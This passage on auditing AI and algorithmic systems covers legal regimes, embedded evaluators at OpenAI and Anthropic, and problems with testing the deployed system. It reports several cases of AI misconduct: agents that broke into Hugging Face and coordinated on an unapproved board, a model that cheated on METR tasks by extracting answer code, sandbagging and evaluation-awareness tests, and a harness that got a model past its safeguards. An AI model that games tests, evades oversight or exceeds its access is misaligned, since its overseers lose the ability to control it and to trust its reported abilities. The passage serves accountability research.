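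This could recreate New York City's problem. Revenue is fairly easy to check, but companies rarely publish their training compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that public estimates of it have typically been too high. If a company publishes no risk summary for a new model, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it broke the law or stayed under the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would cover many more models.

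The table compares who controls each process. For the FRONTIER Act it describes the audits of the largest developers.

| Law | Who picks the auditor | Who sets the scope | Who sees the results | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employer | City rules, but the employer decides whether they apply | Public | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
| DSA, Article 40 | Researcher applies, regulator approves | Researcher, within the EU's list of risks | Public | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
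| EU code of practice | Company | Company and evaluator, within the code | AI Office; public may get a summary | A signatory loses an easy way to show compliance |
| AI Office evaluation | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Company, if it uses one | Company | Public gets a summary | Nothing for refusing an auditor; up to $1 million for not publishing required documents |
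| Illinois act (audits from 2028) | Company | The act and the company's own framework | Public and state get a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Company, from licensed IVOs | IVO, under federal rules | Government gets the full report; public gets a redacted one | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

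## Working inside a company and staying independent

Few laws yet give outside evaluators the right to see an AI company's training records or internal logs, so evaluators generally have to negotiate for access. The company usually wants something in return, such as a say in the questions or a chance to edit the report.

### What earlier cooperative audits gained and lost

pymetrics, the company that marketed a paid code review as a "third-party audit", has job applicants play computer games and compares their results with those of the employer's successful staff. It said it checked each of its models against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it. Outsiders couldn't verify this, because the check happened inside the company. Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University read the source code and reported in 2021 that the software did run the check. The agreed scope left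 out whether people who do well at the games are any good at the job, which a rejected applicant might care about more.

HireVue's audit was also narrow, but the company's publicity made it sound broad. In January 2021 HireVue announced that an audit by Cathy O'Neil's firm had found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and replied that it covered only one use, hiring people early in their careers. The audit hadn't examined the facial analysis that HireVue's critics objected to. An auditor without the right to publish the report can't easily correct a claim like HireVue's.

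Facebook gave the academics in Social Science One, a data-sharing project that began in 2018, the right to publish without its approval, but they still depended on the company for the data. In 2020 Facebook released a large dataset on the web links its users had seen and shared. In September 2021 it admitted that the dataset left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings weren't clear from their activity. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed the problem by comparing the data with a separate Facebook report. Without that report, researchers might have kept publishing results without knowing that about half of Facebook's US users were missing from them.

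For its studies of the 2020 US election, Meta, Facebook's parent company, didn't pay the lead academics and let them decide what the papers said, but its own employees kept control of the raw data. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project from outside, wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the research was rigorous but that the academics had "independence by permission". He advised against using the project as a model, partly because outsiders don't know enough about a company's systems to know what to ask for.

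### Approval before publication

AI companies began with more control than Meta had. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators, who had to get written approval before publishing. The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work and the contract terms as confidential, so an evaluator would have needed permission to quote the terms, even to criticize them. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy and never made payment depend on the results.

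In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a notice at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the post. METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was for confidential information, not for conclusions about safety. METR said it had changed no conclusions and had not softened its tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

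That right mattered for this evaluation because METR's conclusion relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR normally estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of the tests so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts. It was about 11 hours if they were failures and over 270 hours if they were successes. METR considered neither figure robust, but still concluded that the model's abilities on software and research tasks were not far beyond the state of the art. If the benchmark scores were not yet public, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a conclusion that relied on them.

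METR's notice is a good reason to trust what it published. But readers can't learn from it whether other evaluators wrote something that a company didn't approve, and a company can end an informal understanding whenever it wants.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

Outside evaluators first worked on a frontier company's internal systems in 2026. In March, according to GovAI, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about.

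The second case was an emergency in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI allowed an investigation by Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not approved.

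The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, according to Goyal and colleagues. GovAI adds that the investigators couldn't look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and that there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

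In six days, investigators can establish a good deal about what agents did, especially when the agents left a written record, but that is much too short to show that nothing else happened. The agreed scope also gave the investigators no right to pursue an eighth question if one occurred to them during the work. Still, this was the only outside investigation of the incident, and OpenAI could have allowed none. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues say the law's definition was too narrow to cover this one.

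### The September 2026 pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on September 12 with a promise of "employee-like access". Both companies were describing outside evaluators who work inside the company with some of the access its employees have. Both also made promises about publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

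OpenAI published more detailed principles on September 22. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would get time to fix problems before evaluators published them, and could request redactions. A delay is reasonable when a finding would help an attacker, and security researchers routinely agree to one. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a company ignored its own safety policy, since no attacker could use that.

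Anthropic chose to pay Accenture, the consulting firm that helped build Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, to embed evaluators. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two companies had also announced a commercial partnership in December 2025. A consulting firm has the staff to do this work on a large scale, but it may hesitate to publish a finding that would upset a valuable partner.

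Evaluators quickly set out their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18 with more than 100 signatories, lists five:

- Evaluators control their reports and disclose conflicts of interest. The company doesn't own them, has no other significant business with them and never ties payment to their findings.
- Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
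- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redaction is limited in time and protects only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- The company can't retaliate over an unflattering finding by suing, and evaluators have funding that would survive one.
- Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees who do similar risk assessments, except to customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

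Accenture's arrangement may fail the first condition, depending on how large the partnership is. Several signatories work for organizations that hope to do this work themselves, so they have an interest in strict rules about who qualifies, but the rule about other business could still be right.

The letter gives AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation, as an example of how to write such terms down. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, were early adopters. A standard like this helps readers even when an evaluator can't secure every condition, because the evaluator can report which ones the company met. METR's notice in June did something similar for a single post.

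### The companies' case on secrets and security

By October the talks had turned to who would control publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having their own employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

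Developers have good reason to fear that outside evaluators will leak their secrets. A training method can be worth a great deal to a competitor, and an evaluator who has learned it can't be made to forget it. Evaluators who work on site also see things by accident that they would never receive through an API. OpenAI had particular reason to worry because it had just dismissed three researchers whom it reportedly suspected of leaking. The researchers deny having done so. METR itself calls it "very reasonable" for a developer to check reports for sensitive intellectual property.

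Secrecy can also limit which tests outsiders can run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the leading developers, notes that an outsider may be unable to replicate a company's test exactly if doing so would reveal sensitive techniques or require infrastructure the company can't share securely. In those cases, it suggests other useful work, such as reviewing whether a test measures what the company says it does. OpenAI used this kind of review in 2025, when repeating its large-scale experiments would have been impractical for most outsiders. It changed the experiments in response to the reviewers' comments.

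Having evaluators work on site solves part of the security problem. GovAI points out that a company can protect its systems better when evaluators use them on its premises than when they connect remotely. The company can supervise the work, keep evaluators away from unrelated projects, control what they take out and make them wait before joining a competitor. Inspectors already work on site in banks and slaughterhouses.

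Banning an evaluation organization from working at two companies at once has a bigger drawback. Few organizations can do this work, so a ban might leave each developer with its own evaluator, which would depend on that developer for access and couldn't compare it with any other. Banning only individual staff from working at both companies would protect most of the same secrets.

Redaction is the hardest part. Someone with experience of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. Suppose an evaluator finds that a training method rewards a model for deceiving its users. The details of the method are both a trade secret and the evidence for the finding. A contract that lets the company remove secrets but not findings wouldn't settle this case, because removing the secret would leave the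 finding unsupported.

### The terms OpenAI signed

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The organizations work under different terms, and Transluce's are the most fully public.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review, starting in early December, of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior in its models. Transluce gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw written reasoning. It also gets transcripts from past training and test runs. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and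 decides on each request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce controls its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The second restriction could matter more. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal, and Transluce couldn't publish evidence of a similar tendency in a model that OpenAI hadn't released. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still see that evidence, because it receives the full report.

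Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month pilot with a team of six embedded at OpenAI, to be followed by two public reports. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

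Apollo can't publish anything based on what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI confirms it on the record or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from a report based on gossip or a misremembered remark. However, OpenAI is least likely to confirm an employee's warning when it contradicts the official account, which is also when the warning is most useful.

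Employees may not be able to give such warnings. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't pre-approved by OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It's true that nobody enforces any, but the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier.

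METR's terms give it more choice over what to investigate. It sets its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and looks for misbehavior that OpenAI's tests may have missed. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. All four are second-party auditors by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini's definition because they have agreements with the company, but the label describes the purpose of the work only in Goodfire's case.

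Mowshowitz welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce likewise says its own pilot is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

### Apollo's complaint about scope

The dispute over Apollo's access became public in early December, less than three weeks after the announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, arguing that the access offered was less than OpenAI had announced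 and too little to assess the claims in question.

Without the full agreement, an outsider can't tell which side is interpreting it correctly. OpenAI's announcement does favor Apollo on the amount of access. For the first stage alone, OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" (saved versions of a model from different points in training), plus monitoring systems and the behavior they had flagged. Access to one part of one model's training sounds like much less. Chen's word "initial" suggests that more access might follow, and "selected" left OpenAI room to choose. But one of Apollo's four claims is about how OpenAI uses its models internally, and training data from a single model can't test that claim.

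Before Apollo joined OpenAI's safety pilot, it had said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). But it had secured the right to describe publicly the limits it faced, and it used that right within weeks. Under the 2025 contract excerpts, the terms themselves were confidential. Publicity may also have more effect here than in an ordinary contract dispute, because OpenAI cites programs like this one when it argues against government-led oversight.

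### Two designs for a stronger arrangement

GovAI's proposal of September 2026 would make the company justify refusing access, whereas Transluce's terms leave the decision to OpenAI. Evaluators would start with the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They would then get anything else they asked for unless the company gave them a specific reason for refusing.

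GovAI also wants the work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company would publish its response to each report and name a senior employee responsible for it. If serious concerns remained unresolved, evaluators would take them to the board and eventually to a government body. This addresses Apollo Research's worry, raised in September, that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings in their decisions.

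| | Hugging Face inquiry | Transluce pilot | Apollo Research pilot | GovAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six days | Six weeks | Four months | Continuous |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions | OpenAI's tests of model alignment | Four claims about subversion, with the scope in dispute | At least agent monitoring, security controls on agents, and model alignment |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | A narrow set of sensitive information |

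In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) focus more on how much a reader should believe an audit. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 matches best practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the company as a whole. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

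None of the November pilots clearly reaches AAL-2 by that description, because each covers only part of what the company does. Several narrow assessments might together cover more, but only if somebody checks for gaps between them.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties. They call for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry. They recommend a body to oversee auditors, modeled on the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States, and urgent work on making auditors less dependent on payment from the companies they audit. Each audit conclusion would come with the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions changed. This suits models that companies update every few weeks.

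The two proposals fit together well. GovAI's describes how to run an assessment, and *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, describes how to grade one. Their agreement isn't independent evidence, since they share four authors. *Frontier AI Auditing* also has many other authors who work for organizations that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. Neither design fully removes the risk that evaluators who spend years beside a company's staff will come to share the company's point of view.

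### Contract terms to check

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before the company announces the partnership. Six terms deserve attention.

The scope should name the models, training stages, records and dates the evaluator will see, and match each to a claim. Words such as "selected" and "relevant" let the company choose what to show. If the evaluator can't test a claim with the available access, they should drop it from the plan before signing.

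The evaluator should also choose at least some of the questions and be able to add more as evidence comes in. A fixed list is easier to finish on time, so the two sides could agree on a list and reserve part of the schedule for new questions. The contract should require the company to give written reasons when it refuses access, and let the evaluator publish them.

A redaction clause needs a short list of grounds for removing text, a deadline, and a way to appeal to someone outside management. "Non-public information" is too broad a ground, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. The evaluator should keep the right to mark each cut and say whether it affects a conclusion, and at least one body outside management should receive the full text. Requiring the company to link to the report whenever it cites the result also helps, and would have made HireVue's claim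 easier to check.

If the company must attest to what employees say, the contract should set a deadline for its answer and treat silence as a refusal that the evaluator can report. Evaluators should ask for documents or logs that would confirm important statements without the company's help. They should also tell employees about the attestation requirement before interviews, so that nobody takes a risk assuming their statements will be made public.

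It is safest for someone other than the company to pay the evaluator. If the company does pay, a fixed fee in advance gives it less influence than installments, and the evaluator should disclose the amount and any other business between them. Even an unpaid evaluator may be reluctant to annoy a company it hopes to work with again. Transluce, for example, takes no money from OpenAI but hopes for a larger assessment in early 2027, the details of which aren't final.

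Finally, the contract should let the evaluator leave early, say publicly that they left and why, and publish findings that rely only on public information. It should also cover what happens to unfinished work if the company ends the arrangement first. Otherwise a company that expects a bad report could prevent it by ending the assessment early.

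## Checking that the system tested is the one people use

However auditors get access, the company can object that they tested the wrong thing, such as an old version, an unusual setting or a developer's tool that the public never sees. Sometimes the company is right. Auditors therefore need to decide in advance which version and settings their claim is about, and record what they tested.

### Default settings: Amazon Rekognition

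In July 2018 the Northern California branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, facial recognition software that Amazon was marketing to police. The group used it to search 25,000 public arrest photos for the face of every member of Congress, at a total cost of $12.33. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the software matched 28 members to somebody else's arrest photo.

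Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score, and the user sets the lowest score that counts as a match. The ACLU's test used Amazon's default of 80%. Amazon replied that 80% was acceptable for "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that it advised police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). A day later it recommended 99%. Amazon reran the test on a larger dataset at the stricter setting and found no misidentifications.

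The ACLU answered that Amazon gave all customers the same default confidence threshold without asking what they wanted the software for. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* adds that a 2017 blog post on how to search arrest photos, which Amazon wrote with the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used a threshold of 85%.

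The sheriff's office was using no threshold. "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," its spokesperson told Gizmodo, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The software showed officers the five best matches, however weak. POGO's *About-Face*, an analysis by a watchdog group that monitors the US government, describes how Amazon first defended this practice by saying that people reviewed every lead, then went back to recommending a 99% threshold.

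Amazon's objection was partly fair, because the ACLU had not shown what would happen if police followed Amazon's advice. But the ACLU used a stricter setting than a real police customer did. The test also had no human reviewer, so it measured how often the software suggested the wrong person, not how often police would have acted on the suggestion.

The ACLU could have avoided most of this argument by counting the false matches at thresholds of 80%, 85%, 95% and 99%. It could have used the same photos, because Rekognition returns a score with each match. A higher threshold misses more true matches, which gives police a reason to lower it. Auditors of adjustable products should expect the default setting, the company's recommended setting and the settings customers actually use to differ, and should test all three if they can.

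### Chatbots: the app and the API

The same dispute came up in 2024 over chatbots. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the newsroom Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, had more than 40 election officials and other experts grade five models' answers to questions a voter might ask. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that 51% of the answers were inaccurate according to most of the team grading them. For example, GPT-4 answered that people could wear a MAGA hat to vote in Texas, which state law forbids.

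The testers sent their questions through APIs, which let them query all five models at once. Meta said this made the results "meaningless" because its Llama 2 model was for developers. When Meta put the same questions to its consumer chatbot, Meta AI, the "majority" of answers directed users to official sources. Google pointed out that the testers had reached Gemini through another company's service. Anthropic had since announced a pop-up that would send Claude's users to a voting information site, but the pop-up didn't work through the API.

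Meta was right that the test couldn't show how Meta AI performed. But the results still mattered, because other companies were building products on Llama 2, including the chatbot service Poe, and voters could get the same wrong answers from those products. Also, even if a "majority" of answers directed people to an official source, many others might not have.

The testers made a clearer mistake when they compared GPT-4's answers with OpenAI's promise to direct voters to CanIVote.org. None of the answers mentioned the site, but OpenAI had made the promise about ChatGPT, so testing GPT-4 through the API couldn't show whether the company had kept it.

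#### The 2026 voting test

A much larger test led to the same argument before the 2026 midterms. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good collected more than 150,000 answers from seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search summaries. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

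NPR reported in November that Anthropic thought some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit that ran the test replied that it had got comparable results on the web.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since its election safeguards have differed between channels before. On an older policy page, Anthropic describes changing prompts on its consumer site, claude.ai, but auditing how customers used the API. Web search could matter even more, because a model without it has only its training data to draw on. Anthropic reports that in tests earlier in 2026, two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, but these figures don't measure whether the answers were correct.

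If the web results really were comparable, though, the missing safeguards can't explain much of Claude's error rate. The strength of that evidence depends on how many questions the non-profit compared. Suppose Claude was wrong 33% of the time through the API and 20% on the web. By the earlier sample-size formula for paired tests, an auditor would need about 180 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 or 30 answers from each, the error rates could easily look alike.

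An auditor who wants to make claims about what the public sees should test the app, and use the API for samples too large to collect through the app. They can send a random subset of the questions through both at about the same time and publish both error rates. Gardner promised in a statement to release the full methodology with a final report in early November. Publishing it with the first results would have let Anthropic and others check the comparison sooner.

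### What else can change an answer

A chatbot app usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. API customers write their own or leave it out. Testing a model without a system prompt is simple and repeatable, but few people use a chatbot that way.

A chatbot's answers can also depend on the user's subscription tier, location, language and conversation history, among other things, according to NewsGuard. In the 2026 voting test, 32% of answers to Spanish questions were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. MIT researchers are studying how election answers vary by user, but they told the *New York Times* that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy (Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*). A new account with no history is a good control,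 but it represents new users better than it represents people who have used a chatbot for a year.

The choice of questions can also make a test unrealistic. Innovating for the Public Good took its wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people type into a search engine and may differ from what they ask a chatbot. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a one-week sample of 250,000 real conversations, about 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. A test made up of requests for voting advice could find a real problem, but it would be weak evidence about typical election conversations.

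#### Random variation

A chatbot may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. If it is wrong half the time, a company that reruns the question once has an even chance of getting a correct answer and concluding that the auditor made a mistake. Repeating questions helps to settle such disputes, but adding new questions usually does more to make the estimate of the overall error rate precise.

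Suppose an auditor asks m different questions, r times each. The variance of the measured error rate (the square of its standard error) is approximately

variance = B/m + W/(m × r)

B measures how much the true error rate differs between questions, and W is the average random variation within a question. If the model gets half the questions wrong 10% of the time and the other half wrong 90% of the time, B is 0.16 and W is 0.09. With 26 questions asked once each, as in the 2024 test, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. Asking each question ten times reduces it only to 8 points, while asking 52 questions once each reduces it to 7 with a fifth as many answers.

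#### Silent updates

An auditor using an API can often request a dated version of a model. The AI Democracy Projects, for example, recorded testing "GPT-4-0613", according to Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries*. But an app may show only a product name, even when the company changes the model or its safeguards.

Such changes are easy to misinterpret. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2% in three months. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The older version had nearly always answered "prime" and the newer one nearly always "not prime", so neither was really checking whether a number was prime. The model's behavior had changed greatly, but the test couldn't show whether it had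 become worse at mathematics.

Answers can also change in response to events in the world. A team led by Sarah Cen collected about 16 million responses for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated Biden less strongly with almost every adjective except "incompetent". The researchers caution that the news may not have caused the shift.

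An auditor can watch for updates to the system by asking the same few questions at the start, middle and end of a test. If the answers change sharply, the auditor should analyze the periods separately. Questions with stable answers work best, because a chatbot's answer about a current candidate, for example, ought to change as the news does.

### The software around the model

When a model works as an agent, other software, which evaluators call a harness, gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one.

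Test results also depend on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) concludes that an evaluator should describe such a score as the model's performance with that harness and token budget, not as the most the model can do.

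OpenAI recommends different setups for different claims. To compare models, evaluators should give them the same tasks and budget, using one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. To find out what a model can do, they should use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably build. To test safeguards, they should use the methods of a determined attacker, who may write custom software. Testers at the UK institute, for example, got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking material by using a harness that kept reapplying a successful trick.

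This advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover how a product treats its ordinary users, which is the subject of most audits in the journalistic tradition. An audit of that question should test the product itself with its usual settings, even if a better harness would give better answers.

Companies' own scores have the same problem. OpenAI said in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that each score was the highest the model got at any effort level, and it acknowledges that the scores may differ slightly from what ChatGPT users get. One score it published for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a hacking test came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. The model scored 11.5% on that test, compared with 5.5% in the first version of the announcement. An auditor whose results are worse than the company's should therefore check whether the company tested the product it sells.

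#### When the model cheats on the test

METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted the model's cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The table adds a third way of counting and the uncertainty around each estimate.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
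| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as failures usefully measures how often the model completes work within the rules, but it may understate the model's abilities, because the model might have been able to do those tasks without cheating.

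METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower. In an earlier case, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disallowed apparent successes that involved cheating. If an evaluator publishes only one number, readers can't see how much it depends on whether cheating counts as success.

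### Systems that treat inspectors differently

An auditor and a company may disagree in good faith about which system to test. But a company can also build a system that behaves better when someone inspects it.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years with software that recognized official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, in effect arguing that the researchers had tested the cars in the wrong way, before it admitted the deception in September 2015.

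Uber's Greyball program, which the *New York Times* revealed in March 2017, identified officials who were investigating the company and showed them a fake version of its app. Officials in cities such as Portland, Oregon, posed as passengers to catch drivers operating illegally. Uber looked for clues such as a user who often opened and closed the app near government offices, or a credit card linked to a police credit union. Suspected officials then saw imaginary cars, or none. Uber said the program protected drivers from people who violated its terms of service, including those helping officials with stings. Some officials had bought cheap phones to set up multiple accounts, so Uber's staff checked which cheap phones local shops sold. An auditor who creates dozens of similar accounts from one office could be as easy to spot.

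In 2019, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the term "fairwashing" for when a company makes an unfair algorithm look fair. They took unfair models and automatically searched for simple sets of rules that produced mostly the same decisions but looked fairer. A company could present such rules to an auditor as an explanation of its model.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP*, a 2020 paper by Dylan Slack and colleagues, describes a deception closer to Volkswagen's. LIME and SHAP are tools that explain a model's decision by feeding the model many altered versions of the input, which often look unnatural. The researchers built a model that used race to judge real records but switched to an irrelevant trait when it detected an altered one, so the tools often failed to reveal that it used race. The same trick could defeat a paired test that used unrealistic people, such as the parent over 60 with a small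 child in the Rotterdam experiment.

Undisclosed testing is a good defense against all of this except misleading explanations. If the company can't tell which requests come from an auditor, it can't give the auditor special treatment without giving it to real users too. An invited evaluator can send some of the same prompts through ordinary accounts the company doesn't know are the evaluator's, and compare the answers. This needs only black-box access, whereas Goyal, Cen and Ho found in experiments that catching swapped answers from the inside could require access to a model's internal layers. The hidden accounts carry the legal risks of any sock-puppet audit, so an evaluator under contract should make sure the contract allows them.

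### Models that recognize a test

Hiding the auditor's identity may not work against a frontier model, because the model can sometimes recognize a test from its content, an ability called evaluation awareness. For example, a scenario may be too neat or contain an obvious temptation. The US Government Accountability Office kept its chatbot test secret from the companies, but that couldn't prevent the models from recognizing the scenarios as artificial.

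Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, when given reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But OpenAI reports that Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it recognized an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. The warnings about high scores probably revealed that it was a test. The result is therefore decent evidence that the model didn't sandbag in that test, but weak evidence about what it would do if it believed the threat was real.

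Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a test, and investigators could look for that software. A model, however, may learn in training that certain situations are graded and behave accordingly, without anyone at the company intending it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Apollo Research found that the reinforcement learning used on production models makes them more inclined to do whatever they believe a grader rewards.

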